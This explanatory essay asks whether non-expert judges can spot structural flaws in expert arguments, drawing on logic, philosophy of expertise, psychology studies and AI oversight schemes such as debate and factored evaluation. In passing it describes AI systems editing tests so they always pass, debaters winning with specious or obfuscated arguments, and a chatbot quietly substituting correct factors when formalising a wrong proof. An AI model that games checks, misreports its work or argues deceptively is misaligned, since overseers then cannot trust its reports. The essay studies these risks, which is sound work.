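# Can non-experts find structural flaws in arguments whose claims they cannot check?

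## What is a structural flaw, and why ask a non-expert to find one?

A structural flaw is a defect in how the parts of an argument support each other. An argument can have one even if every statement in it is true, and a well-structured argument can still rest on false claims. Some plans for supervising artificial intelligence rely on a non-expert judge, a person who must rule on an argument without knowing its subject. Such a judge cannot check most of the individual claims, so these plans rest partly on the hope that the judge can still see whether the conclusion follows from them.

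### Validity, soundness and substance

Logicians divide an argument into premises, the conclusion they are offered to support, and the inference from one to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, formal logic and the study of everyday reasoning both use this division, and both require a good argument to have acceptable premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Whether the individual claims are true is a question of substance, while whether the conclusion follows from the premises is a question of structure.

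A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has the premises that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and concludes that all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, though its premises are absurd. Another example has the premises that all popes reside at the Vatican and that John Paul II resides there, and concludes that he is a pope. All three statements were true when he held the office, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would make anyone else who lived there a pope. The second example also shows that a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion, so a judge who finds one has learned only that this argument gives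 no good reason to believe the conclusion.

In most arguments outside mathematics, the premises are meant to make the conclusion likelier, not to guarantee it as a valid deduction would. Inductive arguments go from observed cases to unobserved ones, and abductive arguments go from some facts to whatever would best explain them. The structural question for both is whether the premises, if true, would support the conclusion as strongly as the arguer supposes. An added premise can also weaken these arguments, although it can never make a valid deduction invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) discusses this difference under the name of monotonicity. For example, a prosecutor's case from fingerprints and motive looks strong until someone adds that the accused spent the night of the crime in hospital. Judges who see only what the arguer chose to include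 may therefore assess the structure of that argument correctly and still be misled.

Everyday arguments also tend to leave out the warrant, the rule meant to connect the evidence to the conclusion. For example, "The street is wet, so it has rained" depends on the warrant that wet streets usually mean rain. That warrant would not support the conclusion if a street-cleaning truck had just passed.

### The main structural flaws

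The working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems better than it really is. Irving Copi's 1961 logic textbook explained eighteen informal fallacies, and later writers have added many more. A shorter list of structural flaws is enough for judging expert arguments. Four of its examples are adapted from the encyclopedia.

- A missing step: "This drug lowers blood pressure, so patients who take it will live longer."
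- An irrelevant reason: "Calgary is not Canada's biggest city, so it cannot be the fastest growing."
- Circularity: "We can trust the Bible because it is God's word, and we know God exists because the Bible tells us."
- Contradiction: "The survey was anonymous, and afterwards we telephoned everyone who had answered no."
- A term that changes meaning: "Death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so happiness is death."
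- A comparison that nobody made: "Unemployment fell after the government dropped the gasoline tax, so dropping the tax brought it down."

A judge who tested only for validity would miss some of these flaws. A circular argument is trivially valid because its conclusion is already among its premises, but it gives no one a new reason to believe that conclusion. An argument with contradictory premises is also valid, since in classical logic such premises entail every conclusion, but it can never be sound.

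Some of these flaws are visible in the text, such as a contradiction, a circle or a shifting term. Others are omissions, such as a missing step or comparison, and the reader has to think of what should have been there. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied ways of splitting up reasoning tasks, found an example in an experiment with film reviews. One argument's conclusion was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These claims are all on topic, but the judges overlooked that none of them establishes that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer. The reviewer was actually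 pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

### An argument with both kinds of fault

Suppose that a marine engineer defends a design to someone who knows nothing about metals.

1. This bracket is made of the aluminium alloy 6061-T6, which has an endurance limit: a level of stress below which the metal never cracks, however many times the load repeats.
2. Tests in dry laboratory air confirmed that the bracket's working loads keep it below that limit.
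3. The bracket will therefore never crack from repeated loading during thirty years in sea spray.

Statement 1 is false. Many steels have an endurance limit, but aluminium alloys generally do not, and they keep weakening as loading cycles add up. A reader cannot tell from the wording that the statement is false, and would have to know it already or look it up.

The step from statement 2 to statement 3 is unsupported because the evidence is about dry air and the conclusion is about sea spray. The missing warrant is that the metal behaves the same way in both. A reader can ask about the salt without knowing that salt water speeds up this kind of cracking. If the engineer adds the warrant, the argument becomes valid but is still unsound. Switching to a steel that does have an endurance limit would make statement 1 true but leave the gap.

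So a reader without expertise could in principle notice the unsupported step but not the false claim. This step is easier to notice than some because almost everyone knows that salt water is bad for metal. Suppose instead that the tests had used 6061-T6 and the bracket were made of 6061-T651. The gap would look much the same, but an engineer would accept it because the two have nearly the same strength, while a lay reader would not know whether to object.

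### Why supervisors of AI want such judges

AI systems now produce work that few people can check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would find the result very hard to judge directly, because it contains many decisions that could plausibly have gone another way and must follow rules that nobody wrote into the assignment. One such rule is not to calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse the most surprising one, and a breach may not show in the finished paper. Poor supervision can also do damage during training, when the judge's approval is the system's reward. Li and colleagues note that in badly configured programming exercises, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass instead of solving the problem.

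Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided. The common idea is to "reduce harder problems to easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon" (*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute). Three arrangements are most relevant to finding structural flaws.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so neither should get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the debaters narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the argument until they reach a claim simple enough for a person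 to judge directly. This procedure can fail on obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions in which even an honest opponent cannot find the faulty step.

In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will teach a system only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

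Factored evaluation gives each step of an argument to a different person, who does not see the rest. It applies a broader idea, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In Ought's film-review experiment, some judges saw a conclusion with its supporting claims and had to say how likely the conclusion was if all of those claims were true. Because these judges were told to assume the claims, they were evaluating almost nothing but the argument's structure. Other judges weighed a supporting claim against quotations from the review. The whole argument failed if any step did. Ought hoped eventually to have "naive judges" spot-check complex expert arguments in fields they knew nothing about.

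Such plans rest on the hope that judging an argument's logical structure may be enough when its content is too specialized to evaluate. The same hope motivated a 2026 experiment with AI debates about fictional worlds. There is some reason for it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says in its introduction that people can identify a logical inconsistency more easily than they can cope with a complete lack of knowledge about the field, but warns in the same sentence that a sophisticated enough lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge.

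### The right verdict and the right reason

Experiments often measure only one of the two ways a judge can succeed. Verdict accuracy is how often the judge reaches the correct overall answer, whatever the reason. Flaw location is whether the judge can say which step fails and why. A reader who rejects the engineer's argument because aluminium feels flimsy reaches the right verdict without locating the flaw. For the same reason, that reader would reject a sound argument for an aluminium ladder and accept a bad argument for a steel bracket.

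In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make this point about oversight research in general. They observe that most studies have tested whether a protocol helps judges reach correct yes-or-no decisions, and few have tested whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found what is actually wrong with it. Without knowing this, researchers cannot be as confident that a protocol will keep working on harder problems. If judges' accuracy in debates drops on difficult questions, for example, the judges may simply be making more random mistakes. Or the debaters may have learned that specious arguments win, which is much worse because training would then reward dishonesty. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from the verdicts alone. A record of where the real flaws lie can help, because researchers can then check whether the winning debater pointed to one of them.

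To supply such records, Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors:

- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions, most of which an earlier AI model had got wrong, with that model's reasoning and clinicians' criticisms of it.
- Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science, each with a correct solution and a corrupted one.
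- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 very hard science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked or rewrote flawed solutions with the aim of fooling a non-expert who had time to search the internet.
- Python650 has 648 programming problems, with arguments for and against a proposed program.
- CELS has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and at least two specialists reviewed every sentence.

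Recchia and colleagues also had people with relevant expertise attempt the task for some of this material. These participants' scores allow a direct comparison between noticing that something is wrong and saying what it is.

| Material | Flawed items that the experts called flawed | Flawed items whose error they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers (one clinician) | 44% | 34% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 92% | 60% |
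| Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The gap between detecting a fault and locating it is wide for programs and law, but it disappears for Lojban, where the questions were about whether a sentence was grammatical. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because an AI model decided whether each description matched the reference, and two experts can describe the same error differently. The scores also come from people who knew the field, and they mix structural flaws with errors of substance. The CELS reviewers, for instance, marked illogical sentences together with untrue or misleading ones. The scores are evidence that people can detect a fault without locating it, but they don't show how well non-experts would do at either.

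The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Of the 648 Python650 arguments that judged a program correctly, annotators found problems in 323. In the paper's later conference version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) report that the best model they tested identified the fault in 40% of such arguments, and human experts in 26%. They add that experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so some of these cases may have no single right description. A test of verdict accuracy would not have detected these faults, because a judge who accepts such an argument is scored as correct.

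## Can the structure of an argument be judged apart from its subject matter?

The structure of an argument can be judged apart from its subject matter in formal mathematics. A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms, so a computer can check it without using the meaning of the symbols. Most other arguments leave much of their reasoning unstated, and philosophers disagree about how well anyone can judge them without knowing the subject.

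### Proofs that a machine can check

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps to do by hand. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, applies the axioms and checks that the proof has no gaps.

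On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of the company's AI model Claude, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could read. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to what such certificates mean when an AI has written the code:

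1. The formal statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
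4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean, which has had at least one. Several independent checkers accepted it.

Computers can run the last three tests quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof. The first test needs people who know number theory, because a computer would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For high-risk cases, including code from "unaligned AI", the Lean manual advises users to write the statement separately in a trusted environment and then compare the proof with it.

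A paper's formal code does not always match its claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. According to a passage from Xena's guide, quoted on social media by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code did not state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did more, but a reader who could not read Lean would not have known that the conjecture itself was missing from it.

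Experts can also disagree about whether a formal statement captures the original problem. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang-Mills theory exists, which is part of a prize problem in mathematical physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objected that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description excludes this kind unless the prover also establishes further properties of the theory. Neither Lean nor a reader who does not know that "existence" has more than one meaning here can settle that objection.

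A valid Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying argument in English is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code uses five. The Lean code does prove the theorem, but readers still have to check the paper's reasoning.

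A non-expert judge rarely gets an argument that is ready for a proof checker. Before a proof checker could test the engineer's case for the aluminium bracket, someone would have to know every assumption it makes about salt, alloys and loads, and write them all out.

### Toulmin on warrants

Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that mathematics is a misleading model for reasoning in general. In his best-known example, someone concludes that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin called the support for a warrant its backing, and here the backing is a set of statutes. An argument that an animal is a mammal because it is a whale looks much the same, but its backing is a system of zoological classification. Exceptions also vary by field. Harry might not be British if both his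 parents were foreigners, and a reader would need some knowledge of nationality law to think of this exception.

Toulmin therefore called the standards for judging arguments field-dependent, but he did not think that everything varied by field. A doctor and a lawyer who say "probably", for instance, commit themselves to the same degree of caution, although they have different grounds for using the word.

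A defender of formal logic can reply that Harry's case becomes valid in any field if we add the premise that everyone born in Bermuda is British. But this replaces the gap with a premise that a non-expert cannot check, as with the engineer's bracket. A more serious objection to Toulmin is that some warrants hold in many fields. For example, a survey of volunteers can mislead for the same reason in medicine, marketing or political science.

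### Is critical thinking a general skill?

In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), John McPeck argued that there is no general skill of critical thinking, because thinking is always about something. He concluded that critical thinking should be taught through ordinary school subjects. On his account, people who reason badly about a topic usually lack knowledge of it, which a course in logic will not supply.

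Robert Ennis replied in *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1989) that McPeck's conclusion does not follow. The same argument would show that there is no general skill of reading, because people always read some particular text. Ennis distinguished McPeck's claim from two more plausible ones: that people seldom carry a thinking skill from one subject to another unless someone teaches them to, and that subjects differ in what counts as a good reason. He agreed that background knowledge is necessary, but held that many principles apply across subjects, for example that a conflict of interest makes a source less credible.

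Philip Abrami and colleagues tested part of this dispute in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (2008), which combined the results of 117 studies. Teaching a subject without explicit principles of critical thinking, the approach closest to McPeck's, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations. Separate courses in general critical thinking raised them by 0.38, and combining general teaching with subject teaching raised them by 0.94. These results favour Ennis, but standard tests of critical thinking use everyday material, so a higher score does not mean that a student could judge an argument in immunology.

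### The same form can be strong or weak

In *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use probability to explain why content matters so much. They treat an argument as evidence that should change how strongly someone believes its conclusion. By Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

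They apply this to the argument from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy. "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they exist" is a bad argument. But if a railway timetable lists no train at three o'clock, that is a good reason to think there isn't one, because the timetable would almost certainly list it if there were one.

Suppose that a company says of a new food additive, "No harm was found, so it is safe." Before hearing about the test, the judge thinks the additive is as likely to be safe as harmful, a prior probability of 0.5. The test gives a false alarm for 5% of safe additives, so it finds nothing in the other 95%. If it detects real harm 90% of the time, it misses 10% of harmful additives. The probability that this additive is safe, given that the test found nothing, is then:

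0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If the test detects real harm only 10% of the time, it misses 90% of harmful additives, and the probability is:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The company's sentence is a good argument in the first case and almost worthless in the second, although its wording is the same. Repeating the weak test helps less than a non-expert might expect, since ten independent tests of this kind that all find nothing raise the probability of safety only to about 0.63.

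The judge can also reach the right conclusion about the additive while misjudging the argument. Someone who was already 90% sure that the additive was safe would still be about 90% sure after the weak test, which would raise their confidence by only about half a percentage point. The good test raised confidence to the same level from even odds.

The example partly supports both McPeck and Ennis. A person with no scientific training can learn to ask how often the test would have found harm if there had been any, and the question is useful in any field. But only someone who knows the test can say whether the answer is 90% or 10%.

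Circular arguments with the same form can also differ in strength. Physicists believe in electrons partly because of tracks in a cloud chamber, and they call these electron tracks because they already believe in electrons. Hahn and Oaksford point out that this has the same form as arguing that God exists because the Bible, which is God's word, says so. The tracks can still support the belief in electrons if they would be unlikely without them.

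Bayes' rule does not determine where the prior should come from, so two judges who agree about the test can still disagree about the additive. It also offers little guidance on fair conduct in an argument, such as who has the burden of proof.

### Judging the expert instead of the argument

If only the expert knows the deciding fact, the judge may have to choose whom to trust. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Scientists also defer to one another, and he gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons.

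A novice cannot simply defer when two experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what could justify trusting one over the other. He distinguished esoteric statements, which belong to the experts' field and which the novice cannot check, from exoteric statements, which lie outside it and which the novice may be able to check. In the bracket argument, the claim that the alloy has an endurance limit is esoteric, and the claim that the bracket will be exposed to sea spray is exoteric.

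An expert's argument can legitimately persuade a novice in two ways. One is direct argumentative justification, in which the novice has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. Goldman thought this hard to achieve when experts disagree, because novices usually cannot check the esoteric premises and are also "ill-placed to assess the support relations" between evidence and conclusion. If he is right, much of the hope for non-expert judges is misplaced. He gives little argument for this second point, but the additive example supports it, because how strongly a clean test supports the conclusion depends on the test's detection rate, which is also esoteric.

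In indirect argumentative justification, the novice judges experts by how they argue. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other offers none in return, the first has what Goldman called dialectical superiority. He considered this a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. The novice infers that the better performer probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman trusted speed and smoothness much less, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing more. He used this kind of justification to answer Hardwig, arguing that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good, in which case the novice's trust is not blind.

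A novice can see that an expert has replied, but not whether the reply answers the point. Goldman himself writes of an "ostensible" rebuttal. An adviser willing to make up replies would reply to every point. When two copies of the same AI model debate, neither knows more than the other, so the judge also cannot infer greater expertise from a better performance.

Goldman considered four other kinds of evidence: agreement among other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about such evidence. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that ordinary citizens with internet access can find out whether a scientist has been dishonest, avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim without answering published refutations. Sceptics have since objected that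 applying such criteria reliably takes expertise. A layperson may not be able to tell a respected journal from one that prints anything for a fee. The criteria can still expose a careless impostor, but they are much weaker against someone who knows what the layperson will look for, and none of them shows which step of an argument has failed.

### Which flaws are visible in the text

A non-expert can notice in the text signs of each of the main structural flaws, but settling some cases requires knowledge of the subject.

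| Flaw | What a non-expert can notice | A case that needs subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two plain statements that cannot both be true | "The sample is pure water" conflicts with "its pH is 3", but only for a reader who knows some chemistry |
| Term that changes meaning | An everyday word used in two familiar senses | A "significant" result in statistics may be too small to matter |
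| Circularity | The conclusion reappears among the reasons | Electron tracks can support a belief in electrons |
| Missing step | The evidence is about one thing and the conclusion about another | A test on one alloy may or may not apply to a similar one |
| Irrelevant reason | A reason with no apparent connection to the conclusion | A patient's pet parrot matters to a diagnosis of pneumonia, because parrots can carry an infection that causes it |
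| Missing comparison | Figures for only one group or period | A patient's survival after rabies symptoms is remarkable without a control group, because almost nobody survives them |

Contradictions, terms that change meaning and circular reasoning are the flaws in ordinary arguments most like the errors a proof checker finds. A reader who tends to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable can miss even these.

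Whether an argument has a missing step, an irrelevant reason or a missing comparison depends on a warrant from the field. A non-expert may accept a bad inference because it sounds natural or reject a good one because the connection is unfamiliar. Specialists leave out steps that their colleagues already know, so a good technical argument can seem to have gaps to an outsider. US judges have a similar problem when they decide whether the "analytical gap" between an expert's data and opinion is too wide. A non-expert who notices such a gap can ask for the missing warrant, but the answer will often be another claim they cannot check.

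## Do people without training notice fallacies and unsupported conclusions?

People without training can usually tell a weak argument from a strong one when the arguments are a sentence or two long and about everyday life. They miss more weak arguments in scientific texts, and they often cannot say what is wrong with the ones they catch.

An overseer of AI would want judges who can locate the flaw in an argument, but most psychologists' tests measure one of two other skills, which are easier to score. One is sensing a flaw, which means judging that an argument is weak, with or without knowing why. The other is naming it, which means choosing the right label, such as "circular reasoning".

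### Short arguments about everyday life

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, had 58 Finnish volunteers read 120 short arguments and click "Strong" or "Weak" after each one. Half were 24 or younger, and 65% did not know terms such as "straw man". One fallacious argument was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. One reasonable argument was that people should not drive drunk because alcohol slows their reactions and driving requires quick ones.

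They made very few errors, but the test may have been easy because the analysis covered only arguments whose quality three specialists had clearly agreed on. That left 53 of the 63 intended fallacies but only 29 of the 57 arguments that were meant to be reasonable, which suggests that even specialists find it harder to agree that an argument is good than that it is bad.

Ordinary readers can also underrate good arguments. In another Finnish study, 278 people rated 80 one-sentence arguments from −2 (the reason supports the claim very weakly) to +2 (very strongly). One of the strong arguments was that sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections because a similar reform had succeeded in Estonia. The weak arguments averaged −1.11 and the strong ones only +0.19. Ten university teachers with expertise in argumentation rated the same sentences and largely agreed with the lay readers about the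 weak arguments, but rated the strong ones higher.

In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens tested 235 people with no training in argumentation theory. The participants rated 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. Some of the arguments broke the textbook rules for their type, and the participants were sensitive to several of these violations, including some in the arguments from analogy.

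Some fallacies are easier to recognise than others. In the winter of 2020–21, 1,325 Finns rated 50 fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. The scale ran from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified), so a lower rating meant better recognition.

| Fallacy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attacking the person instead of the claim | 1.71 |
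| Calling something good because it is natural | 2.19 |
| Circular reasoning | 2.41 |
| Treating a lack of evidence as proof | 2.61 |
| Predicting a chain of disasters without support | 2.67 |

A personal attack looks much the same on any topic. Judging the two hardest types depends more on the facts. A lack of evidence can be a good reason, as with the railway timetable, and so can a predicted disaster if it is likely. Participants were also more lenient towards fallacies that supported their own opinions. These ratings have two weaknesses as evidence about untrained readers. About a third of the participants said they knew at least quite a lot about argumentation. The study also used its strong arguments only as filler, so a participant who distrusted everything would have looked like an expert at recognising fallacies.

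### Does thinking harder help?

After the first 60 arguments, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri told 30 of their volunteers to go by first impressions and the other 28 to think as carefully as they could. The first group became about a third faster. Neither instruction had a clear effect on errors, but the volunteers were already making so few that careful thought could not have reduced them much.

The experiment also tracked the computer cursor. When people chose the wrong answer, the cursor tended to stray towards the right one first. It strayed less towards the wrong answer when they chose the right one. Wrong answers also took about 50% longer. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri suggest that people have "smart intuitions" about arguments and are at least dimly aware of the right answer even when they choose the other. If so, some readers sense flaws that they never report. But people also hesitate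 more over difficult questions and get more of them wrong, which would produce the same pattern without any hidden awareness.

A reader's thinking style partly predicts performance. Among the 1,325 Finns, the two best predictors were a short test of scientific reasoning and a measure of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence. Together with measures of reliance on intuition and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer, they explained 21% of the variation in how people rated the fallacies. Enjoyment of mental effort did not predict the ratings once the other traits were taken into account.

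In the study of 278 people, four measures of thinking style explained a similar share of the variation, 19%, after a correction for measurement error. The effort people reported was unrelated to how well they told strong arguments from weak ones. Those who did well with one type of argument also tended to do well with the others, which mildly supports the idea of a general skill. An overseer could use traits like thinking style to pick somewhat better judges, but most of the variation in skill would remain.

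### The truth of the claim and the strength of the link

Readers often judge whether the statements in an argument are true when the question is whether one supports another. Neuman, Glassner and Weinstock (2004) explicitly asked people to evaluate the relation between a claim and its reason, but according to Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, the participants judged plausibility instead. Shaw (1996) asked people for counterarguments and found that they mostly disputed the premises, not how well the premises supported the claim. They did better when they rated believability and strength separately, so part of the problem was that they had not thought to consider whether the premises supported the claim. This is a problem for non-expert judges because they cannot check whether the premises are true.

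People may also recognise a fallacy and not mind it. Neuman, Weinstock and Glasner (2006) found that people considered fallacies acceptable in a quarrel but not in a discussion meant to convince the other person. So a judge who accepts a fallacy may have missed it or have a different idea of what counts as fair argument.

Interviews with lay people have had more hopeful results. In one study, participants made up a strong and a weak argument for a given claim and explained the difference, then ranked a list of arguments and explained the ranking. Most of the points they raised were about whether the reasons were relevant and appropriate to the claim. The task may account for much of this. When two arguments have the same conclusion, a reader cannot prefer one because its conclusion is more believable, and has to look at the reasons. Participants were also asked to explain each answer, unlike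 people who only click a "Strong" or "Weak" button.

### First-year students and working scientists

*Fostering Students' Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature* (von der Mühlen, 2018) compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists to find out what better judges do differently. Eight of the psychologists were postdoctoral researchers, and twelve were close to finishing a doctorate.

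Everyone read two texts of just under 400 words about why people smoke. Each text had 22 items, five of them weak arguments. One, for example, explained that some people are more sensitive to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. The participants marked each item as plausible or implausible, with instructions to judge the quality of the argument and ignore their own opinions and knowledge. They then assigned each item they had marked implausible to one of five fallacies: contradiction, false dichotomy, wrong example, circular reasoning or overgeneralisation. In a separate task, they identified the parts of longer arguments, including the warrant. They thought aloud while working through only one of the smoking texts, which made no difference to their accuracy.

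| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Weak arguments spotted | 58% | 76% |
| Weak arguments assigned to the right fallacy | 39% | 60% |
| Parts of an argument identified | 42% | 66% |
| Judgements from internal consistency | 12% | 47% |
| Judgements from intuition | 44% | 27% |
| Judgements from knowledge or opinion | 17% | 11% |

The scientists were better at catching weak arguments, but the two groups were about equally good at accepting strong ones. The groups' use of knowledge or opinion did not differ significantly.

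At these error rates, most of the steps that readers flagged in a long argument with few flaws would be sound. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of them faulty, and students judge each step as well as they judged these items. They would flag the faulty step 58% of the time. They would also flag 19% of the 19 sound steps, or three to four on average, so only about one flag in seven would mark the real flaw. For the scientists, about one flag in five would.

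In the recordings, one student and one scientist both noticed that the nicotine sentence was a weak argument, but only the scientist could have told an overseer what was wrong with it. The student said, "I don't know why, but that just doesn't sound plausible to me." The scientist pointed out that "sensitive" and "susceptible" mean basically the same thing, so the reason added nothing to the claim.

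Checking internal consistency takes effort, because the reader has to keep the claim and the reason apart, suppose that the reason is true, and ask whether the claim could still be false. The scientists spent an average of 34 seconds on each item, and the students spent 24. Judgements that relied on consistency were right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, and in von der Mühlen's statistical analysis, relying on consistency explained part of the scientists' advantage. However, people who have just spotted a contradiction will naturally talk about it, so their remarks about consistency may be a result of finding the flaw rather than the way they found it.

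The low scores for naming are partly due to unfamiliar vocabulary. Among participants who found the naming task difficult, 74% of the students said they did not fully know the fallacies on the list, compared with 33% of the scientists. Students also identified only 25% of the warrants. This matters more than not knowing a fallacy's name, because a reader who does not look for the warrant is unlikely to notice when it is missing.

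The scientists were psychologists reading about psychology, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they had a general skill or knew the field. No item required special knowledge, but familiar terms leave more attention free for the reasoning, and someone who has read many smoking studies will quickly see when a conclusion goes too far. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, suggests that the scientists did well because they could set aside what they knew. That would be encouraging for non-expert oversight, but as Jarrett also notes, nobody tested these scientists on another subject. They may also have been more motivated than the students, since they received 25 euros an hour and the students received 8 euros or course credit, or they may have been better at judging arguments before their training began. If knowledge of psychology did help, the scientists'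 76% overestimates how well they would judge an argument about an unfamiliar subject such as metal fatigue.

### Which flaws do students miss?

Münchow, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts*, developed this task into a test and gave it to 225 students, mainly of psychology and teaching. One text was again about smoking, and the other was about a theory of what happens when people turn their attention to themselves. The two texts contained 20 plausible arguments and 10 weak ones. The students judged 74% of the arguments correctly, but assigned only 36% of the weak ones to the right fallacy. The 36% is a share of all the weak arguments, including those the students had not recognized as weak.

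The published results include a difficulty score, d, for each argument. In the statistical model behind the test, a student of average ability gets an item right with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ). By this formula, such a student would accept about 82% of the plausible arguments and spot about 60% of the weak ones, nearly the same as von der Mühlen's first-year students. The average hides large differences between the weak arguments:

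| Weak argument | Chance of spotting it | Chance of naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Children get a negative impression of smoking, for example when their father shows how much he enjoys a cigarette | 91% | 63% |
| Fewer teenagers smoke by the end of adolescence, so interest in smoking grows during adolescence | 88% | 50% |
| Some people react more strongly to nicotine because they are more sensitive to it | 70% | 42% |
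| Smokers smoked 25% more of the weak cigarettes than of the strong ones, so nicotine content has the most important effect on smoking | 45% | 23% |
| People who received praise rated themselves higher in front of a mirror, so criticism would have lowered their self-esteem | 32% | 3% |
| Attention to oneself makes people more conscious of their shortcomings because they then perceive them more clearly | 24% | 10% |

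The first two arguments contradict themselves, and almost everyone noticed. The arguments about cigarette strength and the mirror draw unsupported conclusions without contradicting themselves, so the reader has to work out what evidence is missing. The cigarette experiment did not compare nicotine with other influences on smoking, and nobody in the mirror experiment received criticism. The engineer's argument for the aluminium bracket has the same kind of gap. If these students are typical, readers will often miss such gaps.

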